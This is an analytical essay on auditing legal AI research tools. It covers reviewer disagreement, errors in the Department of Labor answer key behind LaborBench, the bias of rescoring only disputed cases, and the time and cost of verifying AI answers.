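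Statutory surveys probably involve more real ambiguity than document requests do. Grossman and Cormack's readers compared a document with guidelines written for that request, while a reviewer of a survey often has to decide what the question means. Grossman and Cormack's result is likely to be a better guide to the simpler task of comparing a claim with its cited passage.

Food safety inspections are closer to survey work because inspectors apply a long legal code to varied facts. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial in the health department for Seattle and King County. Daniel Ho, who later worked on both Stanford evaluations of legal AI, assigned half the inspectors to sixteen weeks of peer review. One day a week, each of them visited restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two scored violations separately before discussing their differences.

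The inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when they looked at identical conditions. This rate may be high because an inspection covers many items. If a single difference makes a visit count as a disagreement, a 5% chance of differing on each of twenty items would produce disagreement on 64% of visits. Labels for long AI answers have the same problem, since reviewers can differ on any of the many points in an answer.

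Ho attributes the differences to how inspectors judged the size of a risk and how they interpreted the code, whose federal model runs to nearly 800 pages. Two inspectors watched the same kitchen make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it, though neither had misread the facts. Peer review made inspectors more consistent, so some of the disagreement was avoidable. Across more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups did alone, peer review also raised the number of violations found by 17% to 19%, mainly because inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations began to do so. This shows that inspectors moved towards a common standard, but it doesn't prove that the new citations were right, because the trial had no answer key.

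### Remedies and their limits

Since many disagreements result from mistakes, the cheapest remedy is for the two reviewers to compare their reasons with the source open. The King County department adopted peer review permanently after the trial, but it may not suit every kind of legal work. Ho and Ouellette (2020) tried peer review with patent examiners in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*. The examiners searched more and cited more scientific literature, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier work had suggested.

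More precise questions can prevent some of the other disagreements. Afane and colleagues recommend that survey questions specify the period they cover, whether expired provisions count and how to treat exceptions. The base period question could read: "On January 1, 2026, could any claimant short of wages in the regular base period qualify using a different period? Count statutes and regulations in force. Do not count unused powers, lapsed rules, or rules only for injured workers." At about 230 characters, this would fit even Westlaw AI's limit of 300. Reviewers would know what to look up for Missouri and Wyoming, and the wording excludes Texas.

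But "any claimant" in the new question could mean every claimant or at least one. Tennessee uses the latest four quarters only for people whose earlier claim already used up the first quarter of the usual period, so its rule counts only if "any" means "at least one". Auditors usually discover such ambiguities only when two reviewers interpret the same question differently.

They can then write a general rule, so that similar provisions get the same label throughout the survey.

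| Provision | Possible rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expired but still in the code | Count only if the question covers past claims | Michigan and Indiana are "no" |
| Depends on a condition | Count only if the condition holds on the survey date | Someone has to investigate Missouri |
| Power that nobody has used | Label "authorised, not in use" for every question | California and Washington get this label, and so does Wyoming if no regulation exists |
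| Open to one group only | Label "limited yes" and name the group | Colorado and Texas get the same label |
| Same function, different name | Count if it meets each part of a written definition | Minnesota depends on whether training counts as starting a business |

Auditors should ideally settle these rules before they see any tool's results, because they could otherwise choose rules that favour one tool, even unintentionally. Written rules do not remove all disagreement. Escher and colleagues used a separate rubric for each question and revised the rubrics after comparing labels on trial conversations, but the two authors who wrote them still labelled 11 of 102 responses differently.

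Reviewers can label a case "arguable" when no rule settles it, so they don't have to force it into "right" or "wrong". But Grossman and Cormack's ten documents show that two people may not agree on what is arguable either. A tired reviewer could also use the label to avoid reading a difficult section. Requiring the reviewer to write down the best argument for each side would discourage this, but it would take more time.

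Auditors can then report a range of scores. On the alternative base period question, STARA missed three states, and its answers for Missouri and Wyoming are debatable. Its accuracy is 92% with the researchers' labels, 90% if Missouri's provision doesn't count, and 94% if both states' provisions do. Westlaw AI scores 76%, 74% and 78% under the same choices, so the borderline labels don't affect which tool did better. But a range can't account for misreadings that nobody has noticed, so auditors should correct the plain mistakes first.

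Keeping both labels, with the reasons for each, lets later users apply their own standard. A historian could count Michigan's old formula and a benefits adviser could leave it out, without either rereading the statute. Keeping both is less useful to someone who has to act on the answer. A worker in Missouri who has just lost a job needs to know whether the state will count the latest four quarters, so someone has to check whether the 2009 conditions still apply, even if both labels are well argued.

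## What happens when the expert answer key is itself wrong?

Even a precise question is useless for scoring if the reference answer is wrong. In their 2026 audit of unemployment insurance surveys, Afane and colleagues found 135 wrong answers in a key based on months of work by federal lawyers. Correcting them raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Most of the corrections are probably sound, but the researchers looked for errors only where STARA's answers differed from the key, and they recalculated only STARA's score. The 92% is therefore probably too high, though not by enough to change which tool did best.

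### Where the "no" answers came from

According to Hariri and Ho, about half a dozen Department of Labor lawyers spend roughly six months producing the compilation behind the LaborBench answer key. The compilation has 86 tables and is 200 pages long.

Where a table lists only the states that have a particular rule, Hariri and Ho entered "no" for every other state. For example, the table of unusual definitions of "employer" includes Alaska, Arkansas and California but not Alabama, so they entered "no" for Alabama. This conversion produced 1,272 questions from 20 tables. If Afane and colleagues used the whole set, it supplied about three-quarters of their 1,647 questions.

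The conversion is reasonable, but the Department's lawyers never wrote most of those "no" answers. They may have left a state out because they found no such rule in its law, missed the rule, or recorded it under another heading. The Department hasn't released the citations behind its tables, so outsiders can't tell which. Afane and colleagues describe all 135 wrong answers as omissions by the Department's lawyers, which may be unfair to the lawyers in some cases.

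### The scores before any correction

STARA is more thorough than most RAG tools, which retrieve only a few promising passages. Surani and colleagues designed it to split a legal code into pieces of about 1,000 words and attach to each the headings, definitions and opening words needed to understand it. A keyword filter discards pieces that look irrelevant, and a language model then checks every remaining piece for relevance. In a test on federal crimes, better instructions and the added context together raised precision from 0.58 to 0.98.

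Against the original LaborBench key, the tools scored as follows.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Apparent false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 181 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 97 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 596 |
| Earlier RAG systems | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | Not given |
| Always "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Not given |

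The last two rows should be read with some caution. Afane and colleagues present the RAG row as the best system Hariri and Ho tested, but its figures match an average in Hariri and Ho's paper. The most accurate combination of search method and language model in that paper reached 0.72, so STARA's lead over it was 11 points, not 17. The models tested there, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are long out of date.

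The always-yes row doesn't fit the other results. A program that always answers "yes" has a precision equal to the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". Its precision in the table is 50%, but the results for STARA and Westlaw AI both imply that about 40% of the answers in the original key are "yes". Adding the 135 corrections would raise that share to about 49%, so the researchers may have scored the always-yes program against the corrected key and the commercial tools against the original. Against the original key, the program's F1 would be about 0.57, below Westlaw AI's 0.64. The claim that both commercial tools did worse than this program is therefore doubtful for Westlaw AI.

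### What the 181 flags turned out to be

Reviewers read the statutes behind all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives. In 135 cases the state did have the provision, so the answer key was wrong. Of the rest, 44 were reasoning errors, many of them borderline cases involving expired provisions, and two were system errors in which STARA cited the wrong state's law.

California's section 1375 is one of the omissions. The Department's compilation lists financial hardship as the state's only ground for waiving repayment of excess benefits. But subsection (a) also removes the duty to repay if the person committed no fraud and was not at fault, and recovery "would be against equity and good conscience". Subsection (c) allows a waiver if the employer caused the overpayment by "inducement, solicitation, or coercion". The section's history note dates the latest amendment to January 1, 1995, so the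 omission can't be due to a recent change in the law.

The equity ground is clearly in the statute. The employer ground is less certain, because the survey's category is employer error, which is different from an employer coercing a worker. The section as printed doesn't mention financial hardship, so the Department's lawyers must have taken that ground from elsewhere. They may have known about the equity rule and recorded it as hardship because the state applies it that way. A reviewer could have checked the source of that ground if the answer key had included a citation.

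Overpayment waivers make up the largest share of the 135 omissions. Afane and colleagues list another 52 in six other categories, including 16 on retirement payments and 12 on alcohol or drugs. They found no omissions in Arizona or Kentucky but nine in Michigan, or 29% of the questions about that state. The lawyers had fifty codes to read, and Afane and colleagues suggest they missed provisions because states use different words for the same concept and sometimes put the relevant language in definitions or cross-references.

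Because of these omissions, even a perfect tool would score only 92% accuracy and about 0.83 precision against the original key, assuming the key's other answers are right. Every provision that the lawyers missed would count as a false positive when the tool found it.

### Reworking the scores from the counts

Afane and colleagues don't report how many of STARA's "yes" answers matched the key, but about 585 fits their published scores. The original precision is then

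585 ÷ (585 + 181) ≈ 0.76

Correcting the key moves 135 answers from wrong to right without changing the number of "yes" answers:

(585 + 135) ÷ (585 + 181) ≈ 0.94

Both results match the published table. Accuracy rises by 135 ÷ 1,647, or 8.2 percentage points. The published figures, 83% and 92%, differ by nine points only because they are rounded.

The reported false negatives fit the published scores less well. Afane and colleagues report 69, which together with the 181 flags makes 250 errors and gives an accuracy of about 85%, not the published 83%. After the corrections, 69 false negatives would give an accuracy of 93% and a recall of 0.91, but the published figures are 92% and 0.89. About 91 false negatives would reproduce every score in both rows. The researchers don't explain the difference, but it changes accuracy by only 1.3 points, so it matters much less than the 135 corrections.

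### Only one tool had all its flags reviewed

The researchers, whose own laboratory built STARA, reviewed only a small share of the commercial tools' flags. They say this was because Westlaw AI produced too many flags to review, few of its flags had proved valid in a smaller check, and Lexis+ AI's flags overlapped substantially with STARA's.

The reasons are fair for Westlaw AI but weak for Lexis+ AI, which had only 97 flags, about half as many as STARA. Where Lexis+ AI and STARA flagged the same statutes, the reviewers had already read them and could have corrected Lexis+ AI's score with almost no extra work.

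The smaller check covered three questions: self-employment assistance, deductions for food stamp debts, and the alternative base period. The table applies the share of valid flags on those questions to each commercial tool's full set of flags.

| Tool | Valid flags in the check | All flags | Estimated valid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 3 of 8 (38%) | 97 | 36 | 64% → 66% |
| Westlaw AI | 5 of 47 (11%) | 596 | 63 | 58% → 62% |

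For STARA, 7 of 9 flags on these questions were valid. At that rate, 141 flags would be valid overall, close to the 135 that the full review found. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of questions, but such a small sample could have come close by luck.

The estimates for the commercial tools are weak. The researchers chose the three questions from 40 types as representative examples, not at random. Even if the flags were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 14% to 69% for Lexis+ AI and 5% to 23% for Westlaw AI. This would mean a gain of one to four points for Lexis+ AI and two to eight for Westlaw AI.

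The paper's counts are also inconsistent. According to its text, Lexis+ AI named eight states with self-employment assistance, six in the answer key and two valid additions. That makes two flags, but the summary table lists four for this question. With two flags, the tool's overall rate would be 3 of 6 and its estimated gain nearly three points. The labels for Westlaw AI's alternative base period flags don't agree either.

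The rate varied across two more questions in the paper's appendices. Six of Westlaw AI's 21 flags were valid on the question of which states calculate weekly benefits from several quarters' wages, and none of its 16 were valid on voluntary contributions. With these two questions included, 11 of its 84 reviewed flags were valid, or 13%, which would raise its accuracy to about 63%.

STARA still leads despite all of this. Even if all 97 of Lexis+ AI's flags were valid, its accuracy would be 70%, below STARA's uncorrected 83%. Westlaw AI would need about 410 of its 596 flags to be valid to match that uncorrected score.

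The order of the two commercial tools is less certain. Extrapolating from valid flags credits a tool for provisions it found that the lawyers missed, but doesn't penalise it for provisions that both missed. On the three questions, STARA found seven provisions missing from the key. Lexis+ AI found three of them, so its other four answers had counted as correct and should now count as wrong. Westlaw AI appears to have found five. If the same proportions held for all 135 omissions, the corrected key would raise Westlaw AI's accuracy by about 3.5 points and lower Lexis+ AI's by about one, leaving the two tools within two points of each other.

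STARA can't lose points in this way because the reviewers corrected the key only where STARA's answer was "yes". A fairer method would correct the key first, using the flags from every tool, and then score all the tools against it. Reviewers should also not know which tool produced each flag.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have argued for decades about this practice, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. For example, a laboratory compares a new test for an infection with an older, imperfect one. Where the two disagree, it runs a third test to see which was right, then recalculates the new test's score.

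In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using scores recalculated after a laboratory retests only the cases where the new and old tests disagree. In its invented example of 220 patients, the two tests agree on 211, or 95.9%. A third, reliable test of the other nine finds that the new test was right about eight. After the laboratory corrects those eight results, the new test appears to be right about 219 of the 220 patients, or 99.5%.

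But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, and nobody rechecked those patients. The new test was actually right about 212 of the 220 patients, or 96.4%, so in this example the original figure was closer to the truth than the corrected one. The effect on recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was larger. The new test appeared to detect 45 of 46 infected patients, or 98%, but it had detected only 44 of 51, or 86%, because both tests had missed the same six people.

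Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a score but never lower it. The FDA points out that even a coin toss in place of the third test would improve the apparent agreement. If Afane and colleagues had tossed a coin for each of the 181 flags, STARA's accuracy would have risen by about 5.5 points, to roughly 89%. Their actual corrections deserve much more trust because they rest on the text of statutes, but the higher score alone isn't evidence that they are right.

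In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) also conclude that researchers generally shouldn't use discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Some newer versions also recheck a sample of the results that agreed, but according to the review, it is still unclear whether this removes enough of the bias.

A laboratory can still investigate disagreements without changing its main result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports the results of extra tests on many of the disputed samples but leaves the original scores unchanged. Afane and colleagues partly follow this practice. Their table gives both the original and corrected scores for STARA, but they call the corrected figure its actual accuracy.

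There is also a case for correcting the answer key. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) examined a newer chlamydia test that could detect infections missed by the older method, cell culture. Discrepant analysis had only a small bias when used to estimate how often the new test correctly cleared uninfected people, and this bias was generally smaller than that from relying on the culture results. Its estimates of how many infections the new test detected were less dependable.

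STARA is in a similar position because it found many provisions that the older method missed. Its corrected precision of 0.94 is probably much closer to the truth than the original 0.76, since reviewers read the law behind every disputed "yes". The corrected recall of 0.89 and accuracy of 92% are less certain because they depend on "no" answers that nobody checked.

### How many mistakes might the tool and the key share?

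STARA and the key agreed on roughly 1,375 answers, about 790 of them "no". Afane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically recheck provisions both had marked as absent, so both may have missed provisions in some states.

The method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate. The lawyers found about 585 provisions that STARA also found, and STARA found another 135 that they had missed. If their mistakes were unrelated, the lawyers would have missed the same proportion of the 91 or so provisions that STARA missed:

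91 × 135 ÷ 585 ≈ 21

With 21 shared omissions, STARA's accuracy would be about 90% and its recall about 0.87. The true number of shared omissions is probably higher, since unusual wording can cause both a lawyer's keyword search and STARA's filter to miss the same material. With 100 shared omissions, accuracy would fall to about 86% and recall to 0.79, but STARA would still be well ahead of the commercial tools.

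The commercial tools' flags could reveal some of these omissions. For example, six of Westlaw AI's flags on the question about several quarters' wages were valid. If STARA answered "no" for any of those states, it made the same mistake as the key.

Reviewers could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of 100 of the 790 agreed "no" answers and researching each from scratch. If they found no omissions, they could be about 95% confident that there were no more than 24 among all 790. If they found five, the best estimate for the full set would be about 40. They should also check some of the agreed "yes" answers, since a lawyer and a language model can both mistake an expired rule for a current one.

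### STARA's misses and rules outside the statutes

Of the 69 misses that Afane and colleagues report, 24 came from two questions. One was whether claimants may look only for part-time work. The other was whether a state covers more nonprofit organisations than federal law requires. The federal minimum is to cover those with at least four workers in twenty weeks of the year.

The researchers attribute much of the problem to the keyword filters. They sorted the 40 question types into eight batches of five and wrote one filter for each batch. The filter for the nonprofit question required a general term such as "unemployment" or "employ", plus at least one term from a longer list that included "nonprofit", "charitable" and "four or more", but not the hyphenated "non-profit". A provision with that spelling would have reached the language model only if it also contained another term on the longer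 list, and a better model can't recover a provision that the filter has removed.

Other misses came from the choice of sources. The Department's lawyers recorded rules from statutes, regulations and agency interpretations, and marked some entries "R" for regulation or "I" for interpretation. STARA searched only statutes, so it couldn't find the part-time rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada. Afane and colleagues don't report how many misses had this cause. Even if all 69 misses did, removing them would raise accuracy by only about four points.

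Whether these count as errors depends on the purpose of the score. An unemployed worker in Utah needs to know that the state accepts a part-time search, so "no" is the wrong answer. But a researcher measuring how well STARA reads statutes learns nothing from its failure to find a rule that isn't in any statute. Legislators reviewing their state's code may also want a list limited to statutes.

The audit could serve both purposes by using the "R" and "I" marks to make two answer keys. One, limited to statutes, would measure how well STARA searched the text it had. The other, which would also cover regulations and agency policy, would measure whether STARA's answer was right. The comparison with the commercial tools needs both keys because those tools can draw on regulations, as Westlaw AI did when it cited a food stamp regulation in its answer for Alaska.

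The review also couldn't find any regulations that the Department's lawyers had missed, because STARA's flags all came from statutes. Some of the 790 agreed "no" answers may therefore be wrong.

### How researchers checked STARA's earlier discoveries

STARA had found provisions missing from expert lists before LaborBench. In 2025 Surani and colleagues tested it on federal crimes, reports that agencies must send to Congress, and public commissions in San Francisco. They compared its results with *Count the Code*, a survey by the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, and with lists from the Clerk of the House of Representatives and the San Francisco City Attorney.

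To check the results, the researchers read a random sample of 50 from each survey. The last column below is an estimate that applies the sample's precision to all of STARA's results and subtracts the provisions already known.

| Survey | Already known | New finds | Precision in sample | New finds likely to be valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | About 470 |
| Reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | About 5,100 |
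| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | About 24 |

The precision figures cover all of STARA's results, including those already on an expert list. If the listed provisions are valid, the errors must all be among the new finds, so precision for the new finds is lower than the overall figure. For San Francisco it would be about 24 out of 33, or 73%. A sample of 50 is also small, so the confidence interval for San Francisco runs from about 10 to 30 valid new commissions. For reports to Congress, even the low end leaves more than 4,400 valid new finds, so the Clerk's list was clearly far from complete. A sample drawn only from the new finds would have measured their reliability directly.

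Surani and colleagues also reread the provisions, fewer than 150, that were on an expert list but that STARA had apparently missed. Some had expired or moved, some were outside the scope of the survey, and some were errors in the list, such as a mistyped citation. They removed these before calculating recall. An expert key can therefore wrongly include provisions as well as omit them.

After these corrections, STARA's recall was between 99.5% and 100%. But this counts only known provisions, which may be easier to find than the rest. *Count the Code* searched for typical phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", which STARA's keyword filter would probably also catch. Surani and colleagues assume that STARA's misses are unrelated to those of the human researchers, but they acknowledge in a footnote that shared techniques may make this untrue. On LaborBench, with fifty codes to search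 and a key that included regulations, STARA's recall was only 87%.

The 2025 study treated competing tools more fairly than the later audit did in one respect. For the survey of federal crimes, the researchers read every provision that a competing system reported but neither STARA nor *Count the Code* listed, and they assumed that the competitor's other finds were valid. Even with this generous treatment, Westlaw's survey tool had a precision of only 41.5%. It found 7% of the known crimes and cited 121 provisions that don't exist. STARA found 1,983 provisions, seven times as many as the 282 found by the best competitor, Google's Gemini Deep Research. Surani and colleagues' project page gives the correct ratio, but the text of their paper gives it as 17.

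Checking a sample for relevance also can't show whether the total is right. An earlier version of the paper reported 2,305 federal crimes because the researchers had failed to remove duplicates. Every provision in the sample could be a real crime even though the list counted some provisions twice. The correct total is 1,983, which is 514 more than *Count the Code* found. *STARA Datasets*, the page where Stanford's RegLab publishes the lists, gives the corrected total but still describes it as nearly 800 more than the previous survey. The page also advises users to verify important entries against the statutes.

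## How much labour and money does checking take?

Few researchers have recorded how long it takes to check a legal answer. Published timings range from under a minute for one requirement in a court file to perhaps an hour for one state's rule in a national survey. Trials show that AI can save time even counting the time spent checking, but mostly in tasks where the reader already had all the relevant documents. The saving is probably much smaller when the reviewer also has to search for law that the tool missed.

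### What the published figures cover

The largest figure is for research by hand. About half a dozen lawyers spend six months or more on the Department of Labor's compilation. It tracks more than 100 features of each state's law, according to Afane and colleagues. Six people working full time for six months would spend roughly 5,800 hours on about 5,000 entries, or a little over an hour on each. The actual time may be much lower, because the lawyers probably have other duties and can start from the previous year's edition.

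Vendors compare their tools with this kind of labour. Afane and colleagues quote LexisNexis's claim that its surveys replace "weeks of painstaking research" with minutes, and Westlaw's promise to "save hours or even days". Both claims cover the time taken to produce a survey but not the time a lawyer needs to check it.

Surani and colleagues also left out checking when they compared STARA with people searching for San Francisco's public commissions. They estimate that a search by hand would take 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000, while STARA took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents. The 86 cents is the rent for two graphics processors, which together cost $2.58 an hour, and doesn't cover the time people spent writing the search criteria or reading the results. Somebody also has to merge duplicates by hand, because STARA can list a commission more than once if several provisions mention it.

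The estimate for people is an extrapolation. Two city employees each spent about two hours searching parts of the code that contained relevant keywords. They found 21 and 30 of the 35 commissions known to be there, a pace of 11 to 17 an hour. The researchers used that pace to calculate how long finding about 145 would take. The last few commissions are probably harder to find than the first, so the estimate may be too low.

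The $3,000 is hard to reconcile with the hourly rate the researchers say they used, which came from job advertisements for city attorneys. For 13.5 hours, it works out to $222 an hour, or more than $460,000 for a full working year. They may have counted two people's time, which would halve the rate, but they don't say so.

How much time STARA saves depends on how long its results take to check. At the employees' pace, finding a commission by hand takes 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each of STARA's 145 results, the check would take more than seven hours, nearly as long as the low estimate for the whole search by hand. The main benefit would then be completeness, since STARA found every known commission and the more successful employee missed five of 35. If each result took only a minute, the check would take about two and a half hours and the tool would save most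 of a day.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most detailed timings. A court can give a plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit. In California, companies that buy old debts must prove certain facts before getting one, such as the date of the last payment. Law students working as research assistants checked these requirements in Los Angeles case files that averaged 55 pages. They spent 14.1 minutes per case checking about 14 points.

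The court's own attorneys have only about four minutes for each case. The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, which at four minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time lawyer. At the research assistants' pace, they would take about 7,000 hours. The researchers had three assistants read every case and used the majority's label. Doing the same for 30,000 requests would take 21,000 hours, or a year's work for more than ten lawyers.

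The four-minute review can miss defects. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements studied, but Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

Checking a legal answer probably takes longer than a minute per point. The research assistants had a complete file and knew which fact to look for, while a reviewer working from a statute also has to check its definitions, effective date and exceptions.

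Audits of legal AI rarely publish timings. Afane and colleagues give "resource limits" as one reason for not rechecking all the commercial tools' apparent errors, but they don't report how long it took to recheck STARA's. Reading the law behind the commercial tools' 693 apparent false positives would take 58 hours at five minutes each, or 173 hours at fifteen. That is a lot for a small university team but very little compared with the Department's six months. Enguehard and colleagues timed the lawyers who reviewed contract answers, mainly to estimate how much time automatic triage could save.

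### What makes an answer expensive to check

The number of citations matters most for the basic check, because the reviewer has to open each one. Westlaw AI's answer on food stamp deductions in Alaska cited four provisions, and STARA's answer for Alabama cited one. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims. If Westlaw's and Lexis+ AI's answers in the 2024 Stanford audit contained the same number of claims per word, Westlaw's longer answers had about 60% more claims to check.

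A precise citation shortens each check. In the system Worledge and colleagues built, a language model first picks out quotes and tables from the case file. The software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation from those that remain, and the user can see the source passage highlighted on the page.

The researchers tested this system on another group of law students. It saved them 30% to 34% of their time on finding the date of the last payment, the amount owed and the debtor's address, which all required searching several pages. It saved only 18% on the chain of ownership of the debt, which takes more reasoning, and 7% on proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, which is usually in one predictable place. Neither of these smaller savings was statistically significant. Good citations evidently save more time on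 finding a passage than on working out what it means.

Wrong answers take more work to check than right ones. If the cited provision supports a "yes", the reviewer can stop. If it doesn't, another provision may still make the answer right, so the reviewer has to search for one.

Searching for omissions is usually the most expensive part of checking. One lawyer interviewed by Enguehard and colleagues described searching a contract for key words from the question, then scrolling through the whole document one last time. This method is practical for a contract but not for a whole state code.

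### A cost formula

The time needed to read what a tool cites is roughly:

hours = answers × citations per answer × minutes per citation × (1 + share read twice) ÷ 60

The values in this example are assumed, and none comes from a study. A tool answers one yes-or-no question for all fifty states. It answers "yes" for 30 of them and cites two provisions for each. A reviewer costs $100 an hour and takes five minutes to read a provision. Reading the cited provisions once then takes 30 × 2 × 5 ÷ 60 = 5 hours and costs $500. A survey of forty such questions, about the size of the unemployment insurance test, takes 200 hours and costs $20,000.

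| Share read twice | One question | Forty questions | Cost of forty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 200 hours | $20,000 |
| 10% | 5.5 hours | 220 hours | $22,000 |
| 20% | 6 hours | 240 hours | $24,000 |
| All | 10 hours | 400 hours | $40,000 |

Settling disagreements would add to these figures.

Rereading a random 10% sample costs less in total than rereading everything, but the same per correction. If the first reader mislabels 10% of the 1,200 "yes" answers and a second reader catches 90% of those mistakes, reading everything twice would correct 108 labels in 200 extra hours, at about $185 each. Reading a random tenth twice would correct about 11 labels in 20 extra hours, also at about $185 each. A full second reading is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $185, as it easily could for a worker who loses benefits because of it.

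Choosing which answers to read twice makes more difference. If the fifth of answers that involve exceptions or expired dates contained half of the mistakes, a second reading of only those answers would correct 54 labels in 40 hours, at about $74 per correction.

The formula doesn't include the search for omissions, which needs its own calculation:

search hours = states without a confirmed provision × minutes per search ÷ 60

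We assume that a search takes 30 minutes per state, about half the average implied by the Department of Labor's figures, and that research without the tool takes the same time. The table compares a rule that many states have with one that few have.

| | Common rule | Rare rule |
|---|---|---|
| States where the tool answers "yes" | 30 | 10 |
| "Yes" answers that the cited law supports | 25 | 5 |
| Time to read the citations | 5 hours | 1.7 hours |
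| Time to search the remaining states | 12.5 hours | 22.5 hours |
| Total with the tool | 17.5 hours | 24.2 hours |
| Research without the tool | 25 hours | 25 hours |

For the common rule, the tool reduces the time by 80% if nobody looks for omissions and by 30% if somebody does. For the rare rule, it reduces the time by only 3% with a full check. Searching only where two tools disagree saves more time but is riskier.

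### One reader and a checker, or two independent readers?

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they copy results from clinical trials into a systematic review, which combines the evidence on a treatment. In 2006, Buscemi and colleagues used 30 trials to compare "single extraction", where one person extracts the data and another verifies it, with "double extraction", where two people extract the data independently.

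Single extraction took 36% less time than double extraction but produced about 22% more errors. According to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a later review of such studies, double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. The choice of method had little effect on the combined estimates of how well the treatments worked.

Single extraction resembles the usual way of checking an AI answer, because the verifier starts from somebody else's work. The result suggests that a reviewer who only corrects a finished answer will miss some errors that an independent search would find. But small errors may not matter much if, for example, the survey is only meant to show roughly how many states have a rule. The error counts may also be inaccurate, because the researchers compared the extractions with data that one person had extracted and a statistician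 had verified, and those data could contain mistakes too.

Even two readers don't catch every error. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) bases its conclusion on a trial with 100 postgraduate students. However, "double extraction" in that trial meant cross-checking finished work, which is closer to what Buscemi and colleagues called single extraction.

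### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, doubts that AI saves lawyers much time at all once they have checked its work. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. In terms of time:

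net value = time saved by the tool − time spent checking

In the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. The argument is that AI models generate text without determining whether it is true and often don't show how they reached an answer, while lawyers must stand by everything they produce. As lawyers trust the tools more, a mistake can do a client more harm, and checking becomes more important. According to a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, people overestimate the value of AI because of "an underestimation of the verification cost".

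The vendors' claims and the 86-cent figure for STARA support that last point, because they leave out checking. There is also anecdotal evidence of the paradox. A senior associate told the newsletter Understanding AI about asking a junior colleague to double-check an analysis by Microsoft Copilot because it was vital to a case. The check took more time than the tool had saved.

Checking can be important without taking long, which weakens the argument. Reading Alabama's one-sentence rule on food stamp deductions takes a minute or two, whether the tool saved ten minutes of research or a whole day. The time needed to check cited provisions depends mainly on how many there are and how hard they are to read, so it needn't rise in proportion to the time saved. Checking for missing law does take longer when the search is bigger, so the paradox is most convincing for research in which a missed provision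 would matter.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a legal practitioner, objects that Yuvaraj has no timing data. It also argues that lawyers already verify everything, including memos from junior colleagues, and that improving a mediocre draft is quicker than writing one from scratch. The point about existing checks is a good one, because a lawyer who finds a case without AI still has to read it. Only the extra checking should count against the tool.

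In a comment below the article, a lawyer with more than thirty years in practice replies that invented cases obviously waste time, even without timing data, because a reader can search for one indefinitely without finding it. With a good case database, a failed search usually takes only minutes, so this is less of a problem for lawyers who have one. The lawyer's stronger objection is that lawyers have to worry as much about what the tool left out as about what it included.

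### What controlled trials found

Several research teams have timed law students who were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial, which used GPT-4. The students worked much faster with the model, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. Slow and fast students saved about the same amount of time.

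*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer tools: Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. If productivity means output per hour, the same work would take 43% to 67% as long as before. The work was also considerably better in four of the six tasks, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine.

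These results are hard to reconcile with a negligible net value. But students in an experiment don't risk a fine or a negligence claim, so they may have checked less carefully than a lawyer would.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota is a better test of Yuvaraj's hypothesis because the researchers told the students to check the AI's work. About 100 students had up to 75 minutes to work out a legal rule from five sources, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account of the paper. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this group was told to read the sources, check the model's answer against them and ask follow-up questions.

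The students who used AI still finished sooner, and their work was 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on a later task without AI, which suggests they had understood the sources and not just copied the answer.

However, the students didn't have to look for missing law. The researchers supplied all the sources because students who searched Westlaw would have found different ones, and the searching would have taken too long for a three-hour experiment. The trial therefore tested the part of checking where AI was most likely to save time. Yuvaraj's hypothesis could still be close to the truth when lawyers search fifty state codes for a rare rule. To test it, researchers would have to measure how long lawyers with and without a tool take to find the same share of the relevant provisions.

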